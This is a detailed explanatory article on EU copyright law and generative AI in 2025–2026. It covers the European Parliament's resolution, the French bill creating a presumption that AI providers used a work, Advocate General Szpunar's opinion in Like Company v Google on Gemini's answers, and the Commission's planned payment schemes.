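In July 2025, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee published a study that found EU copyright law badly suited to AI training. In March 2026, a large majority in Parliament asked the Commission for rules that would get authors and publishers paid. Parliament wants rightholders to negotiate their own payment, and it opposes letting developers use everything for a flat fee. It also wants courts to presume, in some cases, that a developer used a work. French senators have already proposed a bill that includes such a presumption.

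### The Lucchi study

The committee had asked Nicola Lucchi, who teaches comparative law at Pompeu Fabra University, to examine how generative AI fits into EU copyright law. In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Lucchi (2025) finds that the mining exceptions don't match the way developers train models. Large-scale training goes far beyond what the exceptions cover, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025). Lucchi also considers the opt-out ill-suited to training because rightholders have no protection until they act.

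The study recommends clear rules that distinguish the works used to train a model from the material it generates. It also recommends harmonised opt-outs, transparency duties and fair licensing models.

Lucchi's reading of Article 4 is closer to Dornis and Stober's than to the majority view among scholars. It fits awkwardly with the call for better opt-outs, which would be irrelevant if training fell outside the exception. The recommendations make more sense as a plan for new rules, which legislators could adopt without deciding whether Lucchi is right about the existing ones. Parliament took roughly this approach in its resolution, which cites the study but only "notes the ambiguities" in how the directive applies to training.

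### From Voss's report to the plenary vote

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had steered the 2019 directive through Parliament, wrote the committee's report. The committee acted on its own initiative, without a Commission proposal to amend. It approved the report in January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, according to AI Law Wiki's *News EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026* (2026). The full Parliament adopted it on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In *AI and copyright*, Szczepanski (2026) says Parliament clearly chose the cultural sector's demands over the technology companies' arguments.

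The European Parliament's adopted text, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), shows signs of negotiation. In paragraph 21, Parliament asks the Commission "to examine whether there is a possible solution" for paying for past uses. The same sentence then refers to "such an obligation" without having mentioned one, so an earlier version probably called for an obligation to pay. Parliament describes current copyright law as insufficient in paragraph 2, but in paragraph 15 it asks for an assessment "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". Some of the strictest wording appears only in the recitals.

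The resolution does not bind the Commission. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all members of Parliament can formally request a legislative proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The resolution got enough votes for such a request, but Article 225 is not among the treaty articles it cites. In its reply, European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission welcomed the resolution and promised mostly to explore things:

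| Issue | What Parliament wants | The Commission's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Voluntary collective licences for each sector, with a right to refuse | Will explore measures to make licensing easier |
| Past use | A possible solution for immediate, fair and proportionate payment | No commitment to payment |
| Disclosure | An itemised list of the protected works used | Points to the existing summaries and will explore the need for more |
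| The EUIPO | A trusted intermediary that manages opt-outs, receives developers' records and supports licensing | Is finishing a study of an opt-out registry |
| Press publishers | Consent for use in AI answers, and compensation for diverted traffic | Will examine how well the press publishers' right works |
| Models trained outside the EU | EU copyright law for every model on the EU market, and a ban on models that don't comply | Does not address it |

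The Commission was already preparing a review of the CDSM Directive, and it has since consulted on ways to pay rightholders.

### Payment through negotiation

In the resolution, Parliament says that rightholders must remain free to decide whether to license their works to AI companies and at what price. It opposes a "global licence" for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Parliament's economic study of 2025 had instead recommended a statutory licence.

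Avoiding a flat rate protects a publisher whose archive developers can't easily replace, because a flat rate might pay much less than the publisher could negotiate. It does less for a regional newspaper with close competitors. Parliament would let such a newspaper join a voluntary collective licence. It also suggests presuming that a collective body represents all press rightholders in AI uses unless they prefer individual licences. A small paper then wouldn't have to arrange to join, but developers would still need a reason to sign a licence.

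For training, the resolution bases the press's "full control" on a working way to exclude content, which seems to mean an improved opt-out. For retrieval and other uses beyond training, it requires express consent. A newspaper that forgot to opt out could therefore have its articles used for training but still refuse their use in a chatbot's answers.

Publishers want more than this. Denis Olivennes, the head of the French book publisher Editis, told members of the National Assembly that the press and publishing were already "in the eye of the cyclone", according to LCP's *Un moment de bascule civilisationnelle*. In February 2025, five French press organisations called for an opt-in because crawlers regularly ignored their opt-outs, according to a report to the Assembly, *Présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d’intelligence artificielle* (Maurel, 2026). But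 crawlers that ignore opt-outs would presumably also ignore the lack of an opt-in. The case for an opt-in is stronger for authors who never had a practical way to object.

The resolution leaves open a problem with the proposal to pay for past training. If a company copied an article unlawfully, the newspaper can already sue for damages, although it may be unable to prove the copying. If Article 4 allowed the copying, developers could fairly object that they had relied on the law and were now being charged for something that was free at the time. But charging only for future training would favour established companies.

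Parliament's opposition to a flat rate makes payment for past copying even harder to organise, because developers would have to negotiate with a huge number of owners over works already copied. Collective negotiations could reduce the cost, but somebody would first have to find the owners who belong to no collective organisation.

Parliament also asks the Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets when the companies "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue", with particular attention to local and regional media. This payment would not depend on copying. It would address the loss of readers more directly than a training fee, provided that the loss can be measured.

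### A list of every protected work

Recital Y of the resolution calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". Such a list would be much more detailed than the summaries the AI Act requires. The requirement would also cover fine-tuning and retrieval, and would apply to companies that build products on someone else's model.

A developer cannot easily tell which of the pages it copied are protected. As Parliament notes in the resolution, copyright arises automatically, without registration, so there is no complete register to check. The developer could instead list everything it copied. For a dataset of 5.85 billion images, the size of LAION's, a list of web addresses averaging 100 characters would take up about 585 gigabytes. A company could publish that, and a photographer could use it with a search tool, but she might not recognise her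 picture if it was listed under the address of a hotel's website.

AI companies regard their choice of training data as a trade secret. Parliament says in recital Y that information about which third-party content a company used is not in itself a trade secret under EU law, but in paragraph 12 it asks for a balance between transparency and confidential business information. Giving the full list to the EUIPO, which could then notify rightholders, might serve both aims. Competitors would not see the whole list, and a newspaper would still learn whether its articles were on it.

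Article 3 lets researchers and libraries mine works without permission or payment. They have reason to worry about an itemised list or a new licensing duty, either of which could cost a university team more than it spends on collecting data. The European Alliance for Research Excellence had asked members of Parliament in 2025 not to reopen the debate about mining. The resolution partly accommodates these concerns by asking the Commission not to restrict scientific research, education or non-commercial innovation, and to consider whether public resources such as libraries, archives and online encyclopaedias can sustain themselves.

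However, Parliament makes the commercial use of research results conditional on "adequate authorisations" from rightholders. A library could still analyse its collection under Article 3, but a start-up wanting to sell a model based on that work might need licences. Authors can argue that without this condition, companies could leave the copying to a university and avoid paying. This concern is realistic, since commercial developers also used LAION's dataset. But the condition could discourage researchers from releasing models for anyone to use.

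### Models trained outside the EU

Recital 106 of the AI Act concerns a provider's copyright policy. Paragraph 16 of the resolution goes further and states that EU copyright law itself should apply to a model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Models that did not comply would be barred.

This would remove the advantage of training in Virginia for any company that wants European customers. It would also require the company to follow European rules even for copying that American law may allow. In another recital, Parliament asks the EU to adapt the principle of territoriality, but only "to the extent permitted under EU and international law". Parliament's interpretation does not bind the courts. A new law could make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling a model in Europe with less legal risk, just as imported cars must meet safety standards.

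### A presumption that the developer used the work

Parliament wants to shift the burden of proof from authors to AI companies that do not fully meet the transparency duties described in the resolution. A court would presume that such a company had used the author's work for training or retrieval unless the company proved otherwise. If the company lost the case, it would have to pay the author's reasonable legal costs.

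The law does not yet require the itemised list, so the Commission would have to propose new transparency rules along with the presumption. In its reply, the Commission promises only to investigate ways to strengthen rightholders' position in enforcement.

The French bill works differently. Darcos, Evren and colleagues (2025) introduced it in December 2025 as *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’exploitation des contenus culturels*, after government-sponsored talks between rightholders and AI companies had failed. The version that the Senate passed, Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), creates a presumption in civil cases that the provider used a work once a clue makes this plausible. The clue may come from how the company developed or deployed its system, or from what the system produced.

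Suppose the regional newspaper finds that a chatbot repeats an unusual sentence from its council article. Under the bill, a judge who found this a plausible sign of use would presume that the developer had used the article. The developer could then answer in several ways. The law firm guide Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) mentions absence from the dataset, a licence, an authorised source and a valid exception. These answers do not all do the same thing:

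| What the developer shows | Effect on the newspaper's claim |
|---|---|
| The article was not in its data | Rebuts the presumption |
| It had a licence or an authorised source | The use was lawful if the licence covered it |
| Article 4 applied and the newspaper had not opted out | The use was lawful, and nobody owes the newspaper anything |
| It copied the article only in Virginia | French copyright may not cover the copying |

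The bill therefore makes it easier to prove use but does not make that use illegal. Maurel reports that France's Conseil d'État, which advises on bills and is the country's highest administrative court, stressed this distinction in its opinion of March 2026. Judges would still decide whether the developer had infringed copyright.

Authors' organisations nonetheless consider the presumption essential. The European composers' alliance ECSA (2026) welcomed Parliament's resolution, and the performers' society Adami praised the French bill in *Vote transpartisan de la proposition de loi IA au Sénat* (2026). Their best argument is that a right is worth very little if nobody can prove its infringement in court. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in the French law journal *La Semaine Juridique*, argues that secret training data empties intellectual property of its substance.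 But an author who has not opted out may still lose under Article 4, even if the court accepts that the work was used.

### How much should a clue prove?

Maurel, the left-wing member who wrote the Assembly's report, gives several examples of clues, including a model's ability to recite a book and evidence that a company used a pirate library. He also mentions output in an artist's style, such as the images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese film studio, that spread online in March 2025.

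Some of these clues are much stronger than others. Suppose that half of all comparable articles are in a developer's training data. Suppose also that its chatbot will repeat a distinctive sentence from 40% of those articles, and from 10% of the others because the user or another website supplied the sentence. If the chatbot repeats a sentence from an article, the probability that the developer trained on that article is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If the clue were a similar style, found for 40% of the articles in the data and 30% of the others, the probability would be only about 57%. A similar style is also evidence about a body of work rather than any one film or article, while the bill's presumption concerns particular works.

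Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, proposed requiring several serious and consistent clues instead of one. This would reduce the number of weak claims but might also exclude a journalist with one good piece of evidence. Judges could instead set a higher standard for a single clue, since the bill lets them decide what is plausible.

### Can a developer prove that it did not use a work?

AI companies' main objection is that they can't prove they didn't use a work. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, warns that the bill would demand proof that is impossible to give, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. Opponents made a similar argument in an Assemblée nationale amendment, adding that a defendant who can't rebut a presumption does not get a fair trial. Maurel replies that companies are responsible for knowing where their data comes from, and that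 the bill would encourage them to keep better records.

A developer that has kept its dataset can often provide this proof by searching the data for the article's web address or passages of its text, much as Fan and colleagues did with *The New York Times*. The search might miss a translation or a heavily edited version, so a court would have to accept a reasonable search as enough. Developers that deleted their data have a stronger objection, because the Senate's text applies to cases already before the courts, and they may now need records that no law required them to keep.

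The French bill also gives developers a reason to keep their training summaries vague, because a newspaper could use a summary that names its website as a clue against the company. Under Parliament's proposal, by contrast, a company could avoid the presumption by disclosing everything. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC9*, tried to add a similar protection to the French bill for providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. The Assembly's culture committee rejected it. The amendment would have rewarded disclosure, but existing summaries are often too vague for an author to learn whether a developer used her work.

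Another of Bothorel's proposals, *Amendement N° AC8* (2026), would limit the presumption to works whose owners had opted out. This would spare developers from defending uses that Article 4 clearly allows. But an author who had not opted out might still have a claim if the developer took her book from a pirate library, because Article 4 requires lawful access. Under the amendment, she would have to prove the copying without the presumption.

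Companies also fear many lawsuits. Maurel answers that suing is expensive for rightholders and that developers would have more reason to buy licences before a dispute began. Both effects are plausible. The presumption would most help collecting societies and large publishers, which can afford lawyers, while a freelance journalist would still have to pay to start a case. A developer spends about as much searching a dataset for a €100 claim as for a €1 million claim, so many small claims could seriously burden a start-up.

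### The bill stalls in the National Assembly

The Conseil d'État found no conflict with EU law, because member states may generally set their own rules of evidence. However, in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case cited in Maurel's report, the Court of Justice allowed judges to rely on serious and consistent indirect evidence but not on a presumption that applied automatically whenever certain facts were present. The French bill probably complies with that ruling because it lets the judge decide what is plausible and the developer rebut the presumption.

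The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, but it has moved much more slowly in the Assembly. The culture committee approved it without changes, and it was due for debate on 11 June, a day reserved for a smaller political group's proposals. Debate on such days ends when time runs out, so opponents can delay a bill by proposing many amendments. Two days before the scheduled debate, Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that there were more than a hundred amendments and thought a debate unlikely.

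The Socialist group put the bill on the agenda again for 19 November. By then, Mistral and the industry association AFNUM were campaigning against it (Satellifacts, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). Digital companies warned that some AI models might leave France, without naming any (Boero, *Les Français privés de certaines IA*, 2026). The cultural sector replied that France did not have to choose between technological and cultural power (Satellifacts, *IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026).

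The culture committee backed a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026). The far-right National Rally then proposed a series of changes to it, after President Macron's party had also tried to slow the bill, Burnod reported. The Assembly ran out of time the next day before reaching the bill (Journal du Net (2026), *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*). The bill now needs another place on the agenda, and if the Assembly changes the text, the Senate will have to consider it again.

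## November 2026: the Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice that AI developers may, as a rule, train on protected works without permission unless the rightholder has opted out. He was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles to answer questions. In his view, a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but its provider can infringe the publisher's rights if the answer retells it so closely that readers no longer need the original, or if the chatbot got around a paywall. If the judges agree, a newspaper that has not opted out will earn nothing from training and will have a claim over only some of the answers that use its reporting.

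### An article about dolphins

Like Company's site balatonkornyeke.hu publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertisements. On 21 July 2023, it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. An unknown user later asked Gemini for a summary of the article in Hungarian.

Gemini's answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that length and width would hold 1,875 cubic metres if it were 5 metres deep throughout.

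Like Company claims that Google infringed its rights continuously between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024, first through Bard and then through Gemini. It relies only on the press publishers' right and confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles. It therefore does not have to prove that it acquired the journalists' rights, but the publishers' right covers only online uses and does not last long. Protection for the dolphin article expired at the end of 2025, although Like Company can still claim for earlier uses.

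Rátz, speaking for Like Company, told the judges that "the fair compensation of publishers in the age of AI" was at stake, Courthouse News reported. Google replied that chatbots generate new text and do not retrieve stored articles. However, a chatbot that uses retrieval does fetch pages.

### Four questions from Budapest

The Hungarian court asked two questions about a chatbot's answers and two about training. Szpunar wants the Court of Justice to answer only the first pair, but he gives his views on all four:

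| Question | Should the Court answer it? | Szpunar's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does showing a publication's content in an answer make it available to the public? | Yes | Yes, if answers systematically reuse its form of expression closely enough to replace it |
| 2. Does training involve reproduction? | No | Yes |
| 3. Does Article 4 cover those reproductions? | No | As a rule, yes |
| 4. Does showing the content in an answer count as reproduction by the provider? | Yes | It can, depending on how the chatbot got the article and how closely the answer follows it |

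The European Commission wanted the Court to reject the whole referral. Quintais writes in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) that Szpunar disagreed, although Szpunar found that the Hungarian judges had described the technology imprecisely and had not properly explained whether Like Company counts as a press publisher. Szpunar called the judges "evidently lost in the AI landscape" and took this as a reason to guide them. They will still have to check Like Company's status and the facts.

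An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, but the judges follow most of them, according to AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). AFP expects the judgment within six months of the opinion, by about May 2027. The judges had not ruled by early December, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

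Each side could find support in the opinion. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) emphasised the risk to Google from Gemini's answers. A Google spokesperson told AFP that Szpunar recognises EU law allows training on publicly accessible information.

### Why Szpunar calls the training questions hypothetical

The Court of Justice answers questions only if they help a national court decide a real dispute. Szpunar argues that the training questions do not, and one of his two reasons is that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. If Bonadio and colleagues are right that the training data ended five months before the dolphin article appeared, that article can't have been part of it.

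Second, the press publishers' right covers the "online use" of press publications, and Szpunar does not think training is an online use. On this view, no newspaper in the EU could use that right against training, even if it had opted out. Newspapers would have to rely on copyright in the individual articles and show that their journalists had transferred the necessary rights.

The directive provides a good argument against this. Article 4 is an exception to several rights, including the press publishers' right. If mining could never infringe that right, legislators would have had no reason to include it in Article 4. Szpunar's interpretation is still consistent with Article 4 if some mining is an online use and training is not. For example, it might be an online use when an internet service analyses this morning's articles to show its users which topics are in the news. But the distinction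 is subtle, and the Court could avoid it by relying only on the lack of evidence.

If the judges follow Szpunar, the first generative AI case before them will end without a binding answer on whether Article 4 covers training. National courts could cite his views but would not have to adopt them. He warns in his introduction that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

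### Training: territory, copies and the model

The opinion treats training and answers separately, although Szpunar had seemed doubtful about doing so at the hearing. Google compared them to copying a book and then distributing the copy, which copyright law assesses as separate acts, and relied on *Austro-Mechana*, a judgment about cloud storage. According to Guadamuz, who hoped the Court would separate training from answers, Szpunar objected that *Austro-Mechana* concerned private copying.

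On training, Szpunar first examines whether EU law can protect works against training that takes place outside the EU. Like Company argued that the place of training should not matter, because technology companies could otherwise escape European copyright by moving their servers abroad. This danger is real, but since copyright is territorial, it is more a reason to change the law than a reading of it. Retrieval raises less difficulty. Szpunar considers that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's answers without breaching territoriality. A Hungarian reader who gets an answer about Lake Balaton is a member of the Hungarian public, wherever Google trained the model.

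Szpunar then finds that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. A developer therefore needs an exception or a licence for copies that EU law governs. He considers the trained model separately from the training and the stages before it. This matters because a model can be in a different place from the copies used to train it and can exist for much longer. In *GEMA v Suno*, for instance, the Munich court applied American law to the training but German law to the copies of songs it found in models on German servers.

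### Article 4 and its conditions

Szpunar interprets Article 4 by its wording, context and purpose, and reaches the same conclusion about its scope as most scholars in the earlier dispute. Cornelißen explains that two conditions limit what developers can do under the article.

The first is lawful access. A developer may not collect training data from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection. This fits the Munich court's finding that Suno had no lawful access to recordings it took from YouTube by bypassing the rolling cipher. But the word "obviously" leaves a gap. If a local blog republishes the newspaper's council article without permission, a crawler cannot easily detect that the copy is illegal.

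The second condition is the opt-out. Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended, the instruction Google introduced for its Gemini models, as valid ways to opt out. A statement in a website's terms may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The Hamburg appeal court took a similar approach in the case over Kneschke's photograph when it asked what software could interpret in 2021.

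Szpunar thinks common standards would be ideal and are coming. Cornelißen mentions a shared robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft want to respect. With this signal, newspapers should not have to list each of those companies' crawlers, but it does not cover retrieval.

Szpunar refers authors to the training summaries required by the AI Act if they want to check whether a developer respected their opt-out. This is the weakest part of his answer on opt-outs, because the large developers' summaries are too vague to show a newspaper whether its pages were copied.

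### The three-step test

Szpunar also concludes that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of Article 4. The first step of the test limits exceptions to special cases. Although any company can use Article 4, it covers only copies made for automated analysis of works that the company can lawfully access and whose owners have not objected.

The second step is harder to satisfy because Szpunar concedes that a market for training licences already exists (point 122) and that free training would reduce licensing revenue (point 135). Schrepel cites both points in a catalogue of the opinion's claims about the market. Given these concessions, developers cannot argue that rightholders lose no licensing fees. They can still argue that a publisher can keep its place in the market by opting out, but that argument depends on how well the opt-out works.

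Rightholders also fear that AI output will compete with their work even when it does not copy it. At point 130, Szpunar gives the traditional reply that copyright does not protect against competition as such. That reply is weaker than usual in this case because Article 4 permits the copying that makes the competition possible.

The third step prohibits only unreasonable harm, so an exception can pass even if it costs authors some money. Szpunar says at point 137 that individual licensing would have considerable transaction costs. That is a good reason not to make a developer ask millions of people for permission, but a much weaker reason to let the developer use their work for free, because a law could set a price and spare both sides the negotiations. Szpunar himself says at point 151 that a tariff may be preferable to bilateral licensing where transaction costs are high.

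His remark is close to the 1967 view of the test's drafters that payment can make the harm from an exception reasonable. But Article 4 contains no tariff, and his remark does not create one. Campaigners for payment can still quote it to argue that a statutory fee would be practical, and developers can quote his conclusion that the existing exception passes the test without a fee.

### A rule for chatbot answers

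Retrieval is an online use, so the press publishers' right applies to it. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly allow chatbots to use any article they leave freely accessible. As Schrepel points out, Szpunar notes that Google's crawlers serve both its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may harm how it appears in search results. A publisher may therefore leave its site open only because it wants to stay in the search engine.

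The chatbot can make technical copies of an article while fetching and processing it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would consider two factors in deciding whether the use is reproduction under the publishers' right. The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around an effective technical measure such as a paywall. The second is whether the answer merely reports facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Schrepel and Rijo both say that either unlawful access or such reuse is enough for infringement.

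For the newspaper's article about the council budget, the rule would work like this:

| What the chatbot does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads the free page and reports that the council rejected the budget | Free |
| Reads the free page and closely retells the article, with its structure and turns of phrase | Reproduction, if the user recognisably gets the article and can skip the original |
| Produces such retellings systematically when users ask about the article | Also makes the article available to the public |
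| Gets around the paywall and reports only the result of the vote | Reproduction, because of the unlawful access |

A chatbot provider cannot defend a close retelling of an article just by showing that the model changed some words or predicted them one at a time. This seems right, since a reader who gets a lightly reworded article has no more reason to visit the newspaper's website than one who gets a word-for-word copy.

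The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate, credible and effective measures against them. Cornelißen suggests these measures could include instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of passages it can reuse, and comparing its answer with the original.

The part about access may not help a newspaper that relies on robots.txt. The file lists pages that crawlers should avoid but does not block them, so a court could decide that ignoring it does not count as getting around an *effective* measure. Robots.txt could then be enough to opt a page out of training but not to keep a chatbot from using it in an answer. A login or a system that blocks bots would be safer.

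National courts will also have to decide when recognisable answers become systematic. A newspaper that asks about 100 of its articles and gets close retellings of 80 has a strong case, but if it gets only two, the provider can say that its precautions mostly work. Publishers will want to keep records of all their tests, including those that produced no close retelling, because the worst answers alone are weak evidence of how often users receive them.

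### Lost readers and free facts

Szpunar's infringement test combines recognition with replacement. A publisher has to show that an answer resembles its article *and* that users could do without the article as a result. The replacement requirement helps the chatbot provider. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, the study of this referral mentioned in connection with the three-step test, accepts that an output's ability to replace the original is not a formal criterion for infringement, but considers it relevant to whether an exception applies.

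The publishers' right therefore does not cover the loss of many readers. Someone who only wants to know whether the budget passed can get that from one sentence of facts. If 10,000 people do this and each would have brought the newspaper one cent in advertising revenue, the newspaper loses €100 and has no claim, even if it spent €300 sending a journalist to the meeting. Szpunar accepts this result because the right protects a publisher's investment in its publications without giving it a monopoly on the news. A monopoly would be worse because it could let the first newspaper to report the vote stop others from telling people about it.

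Chatbot providers can therefore easily avoid paying by instructing the model to report facts in its own words, link to the source and stay away from paywalled pages. A newspaper can then charge only for what this leaves out, such as longer extracts, paywalled articles and a dependable feed of new stories. Several of the deals publishers have made since 2023 cover these things. The rule would also benefit publishers that put their articles behind a paywall more than those, such as Like Company, that rely on advertising on open pages.

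### Applying the rule to Gemini's answer

Rijo reports that, by this test, the answer about Kozsó's dolphins does not appear to infringe Like Company's right. Anyone could read the article for free, so Gemini did not bypass a paywall. The parts that make the answer sound like a detailed news report, including the pool and its critics, were invented.

IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) summarised the referral as being about answers "partially identical" to content on a newspaper's website. In this example, Gemini may have had little left to copy, because the user's request already named the website, the singer, the dolphins and the lake. It could have repeated those facts without using the article. Szpunar presumes that the chatbot used Like Company's articles for its answers, but this answer is poor evidence of that because it is full of invented details.

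Gemini's unreliability helps Google here, because a faithful retelling in the journalist's own style would have been much riskier for the company, even though it would have been more useful to the reader.

Like Company also faces a problem with the word "systematically", because it alleges continuous infringement over almost a year but gives only one answer as an example. Szpunar adds at point 238 that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. The Hungarian court could still reach a different conclusion if Like Company has better examples. But on the evidence described in the opinion, Like Company could lose there even if the Court of Justice accepts its argument about chatbots.

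### Do publishers bargain from strength?

Schrepel mainly criticises the opinion's economics. He and a second reader went through it separately and found 34 claims about the market, 18 of them unsourced. For the other 16, Szpunar cites material such as scholarship, American rulings, studies for EU institutions, and blog posts by Google and Cloudflare. The only measurement of traffic, prices or substitution he cites is a disputed statistic about searches that end without a click.

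Schrepel acknowledges that missing sources do not make the claims wrong. Some are standard economics. But he disputes the claim that publishers will have a "strong bargaining position", which underlies Szpunar's conclusion that his rule strikes a fair balance. Eight points earlier in the opinion, Szpunar himself noted the risk to a publisher's display in search results. Schrepel adds that the opinion cites none of the competition authorities that have examined the relationship between publishers and Google.

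Schrepel's argument is stronger for newspapers whose competitors report the same events, even after Google let publishers opt out of its AI search features in June 2026. Szpunar's claim may hold for a publisher with exclusive reporting or for publishers negotiating as a group.

The criticism damages the rule less than it might seem. Szpunar bases the distinction between expression and facts on what the press publishers' right protects, and that reasoning would hold even if every newspaper were in a weak bargaining position. If publishers cannot bargain, legislators and competition authorities can address that without giving them rights over facts.

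The Court of Justice had already dealt with bargaining power on 12 May 2026, in a case that Meta brought over Italian rules on paying publishers. The judges recognised that publishers are in a weaker position because only the platforms have the information needed to value the publishers' content, according to CEPIC's *EPC welcomes landmark CJEU ruling protecting publishers' rights against tech giants*, a statement by the European Publishers Council. Platforms must supply the necessary data and may not make news less visible in search results during negotiations. The council represents publishers and stresses their victories, but Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* points out that the Court also confirmed that there is no general obligation to pay press publishers, and that states cannot impose payment on a service that neither uses their publications nor intends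 to.

On 19 November, sixteen days after his opinion on Gemini, Szpunar relied on that judgment in a case about a Belgian law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026) summarises his view that a state may set up negotiations supervised by a public authority and require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out a price. A publisher must remain free to refuse a licence or grant one without charge, and the state cannot force either side to sign a contract.

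His two opinions are reasonably compatible. The first defines which uses need permission, and the second allows member states to help publishers negotiate over those uses. A regulator in Brussels or Rome could require a chatbot provider to disclose how often it retrieves a newspaper's articles, which would help the newspaper set a price. But a provider whose answers contain only facts could argue that it doesn't need a licence, in which case there would be no licence for the regulator to price.

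### The case for a narrower judgment

Six months before the opinion, the European Copyright Society asked the judges to be careful. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) accept that Like Company has a plausible complaint, but they call the referral "factually murky" and warn that a ruling on such a problematic referral could have far-reaching consequences.

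Quintais, who helped draft the society's comment, compares it with Szpunar's opinion. Szpunar and the society both wanted the Court to consider the two questions about answers together, and both distinguished between the technologies involved. But the society did not propose anything like Szpunar's test of systematic recognisability. It wanted the Court to stay within the limits of the press publishers' right and avoid drawing broad conclusions from an uncertain record.

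The dolphin answer supports this caution. Judges would ideally compare several real answers with the articles behind them before drawing a line between a lawful summary and an infringing retelling. Here they have only one answer, which is mostly invented and comes from an early version of a chatbot that Google has since changed many times. A rule based on so little evidence could be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

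A broad ruling could also contribute to a licensing economy, in which people need permission, and often have to pay, for uses that copyright used to leave free. If recognisable structure and turns of phrase were enough to require a licence, even when the answer did not replace the article, a student's online summary tool or a small news digest might need licences as well as chatbots. Large companies could afford them more easily. Szpunar's requirement of replacement reduces this danger, which is a point in its favour even if it makes things harder for publishers.

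However, a very narrow judgment would leave publishers and developers unsure for years about what they can do without a contract, even though millions of people already ask chatbots about the news. The Court could take a middle course by confirming that the publishers' right applies to retrieval and protects expression but not facts, and leaving detailed questions about systematic answers and suitable precautions to a case with better evidence.

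The Court may soon have a case better suited to answering questions about Article 4. Hungarian courts have referred two more cases about generative AI and copyright to it, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* (C-806/26) and *Mobilguru* (C-829/26). Germany's Federal Court of Justice could add a third on 17 December 2026, when it announces its decision in *Kneschke v LAION*. Kneschke can prove that someone copied his work to build a training dataset, which Like Company cannot, so the Court would find it harder to call questions about Article 4 hypothetical in his case.

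## 2026: competing designs for a payment scheme

The European Commission plans to propose copyright legislation in 2027. Scholars, Mistral, Open Future and the German government have designed schemes to make AI companies pay. Most of these schemes would charge for supplying or using AI in the EU, wherever the company trained its model. They differ on whether authors could still refuse to have their work used and on who should get the money.

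### The Commission's timetable

The Commission began with a call for evidence on a planned directive, open from 13 May to 25 June 2026. Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU legislation, lists the directive's aims as including easier licensing between rightholders and AI providers, action against piracy of live events, and help for researchers. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to get protected content, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* describes the call as formal confirmation that new legislation was coming.

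A longer questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, followed on 29 September. It has separate pages on generative AI in general, on licensing and enforcement, and on AI imitations of performers. Rightholders, AI companies, research organisations and national authorities could answer until 3 November, according to the Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. Szpunar delivered his opinion on the day of the deadline, so most respondents had to discuss Article 4 without it.

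*Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's work programme schedules a legislative package, including copyright, for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a text. The 2019 directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, authors would receive the first payments in about 2032.

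The European Commission has not committed to a levy or a remuneration right. In its reply to Parliament, it linked its licensing plans to payment that respects a work's "market value", which a flat percentage of revenue does not take into account.

### Two calls from national governments

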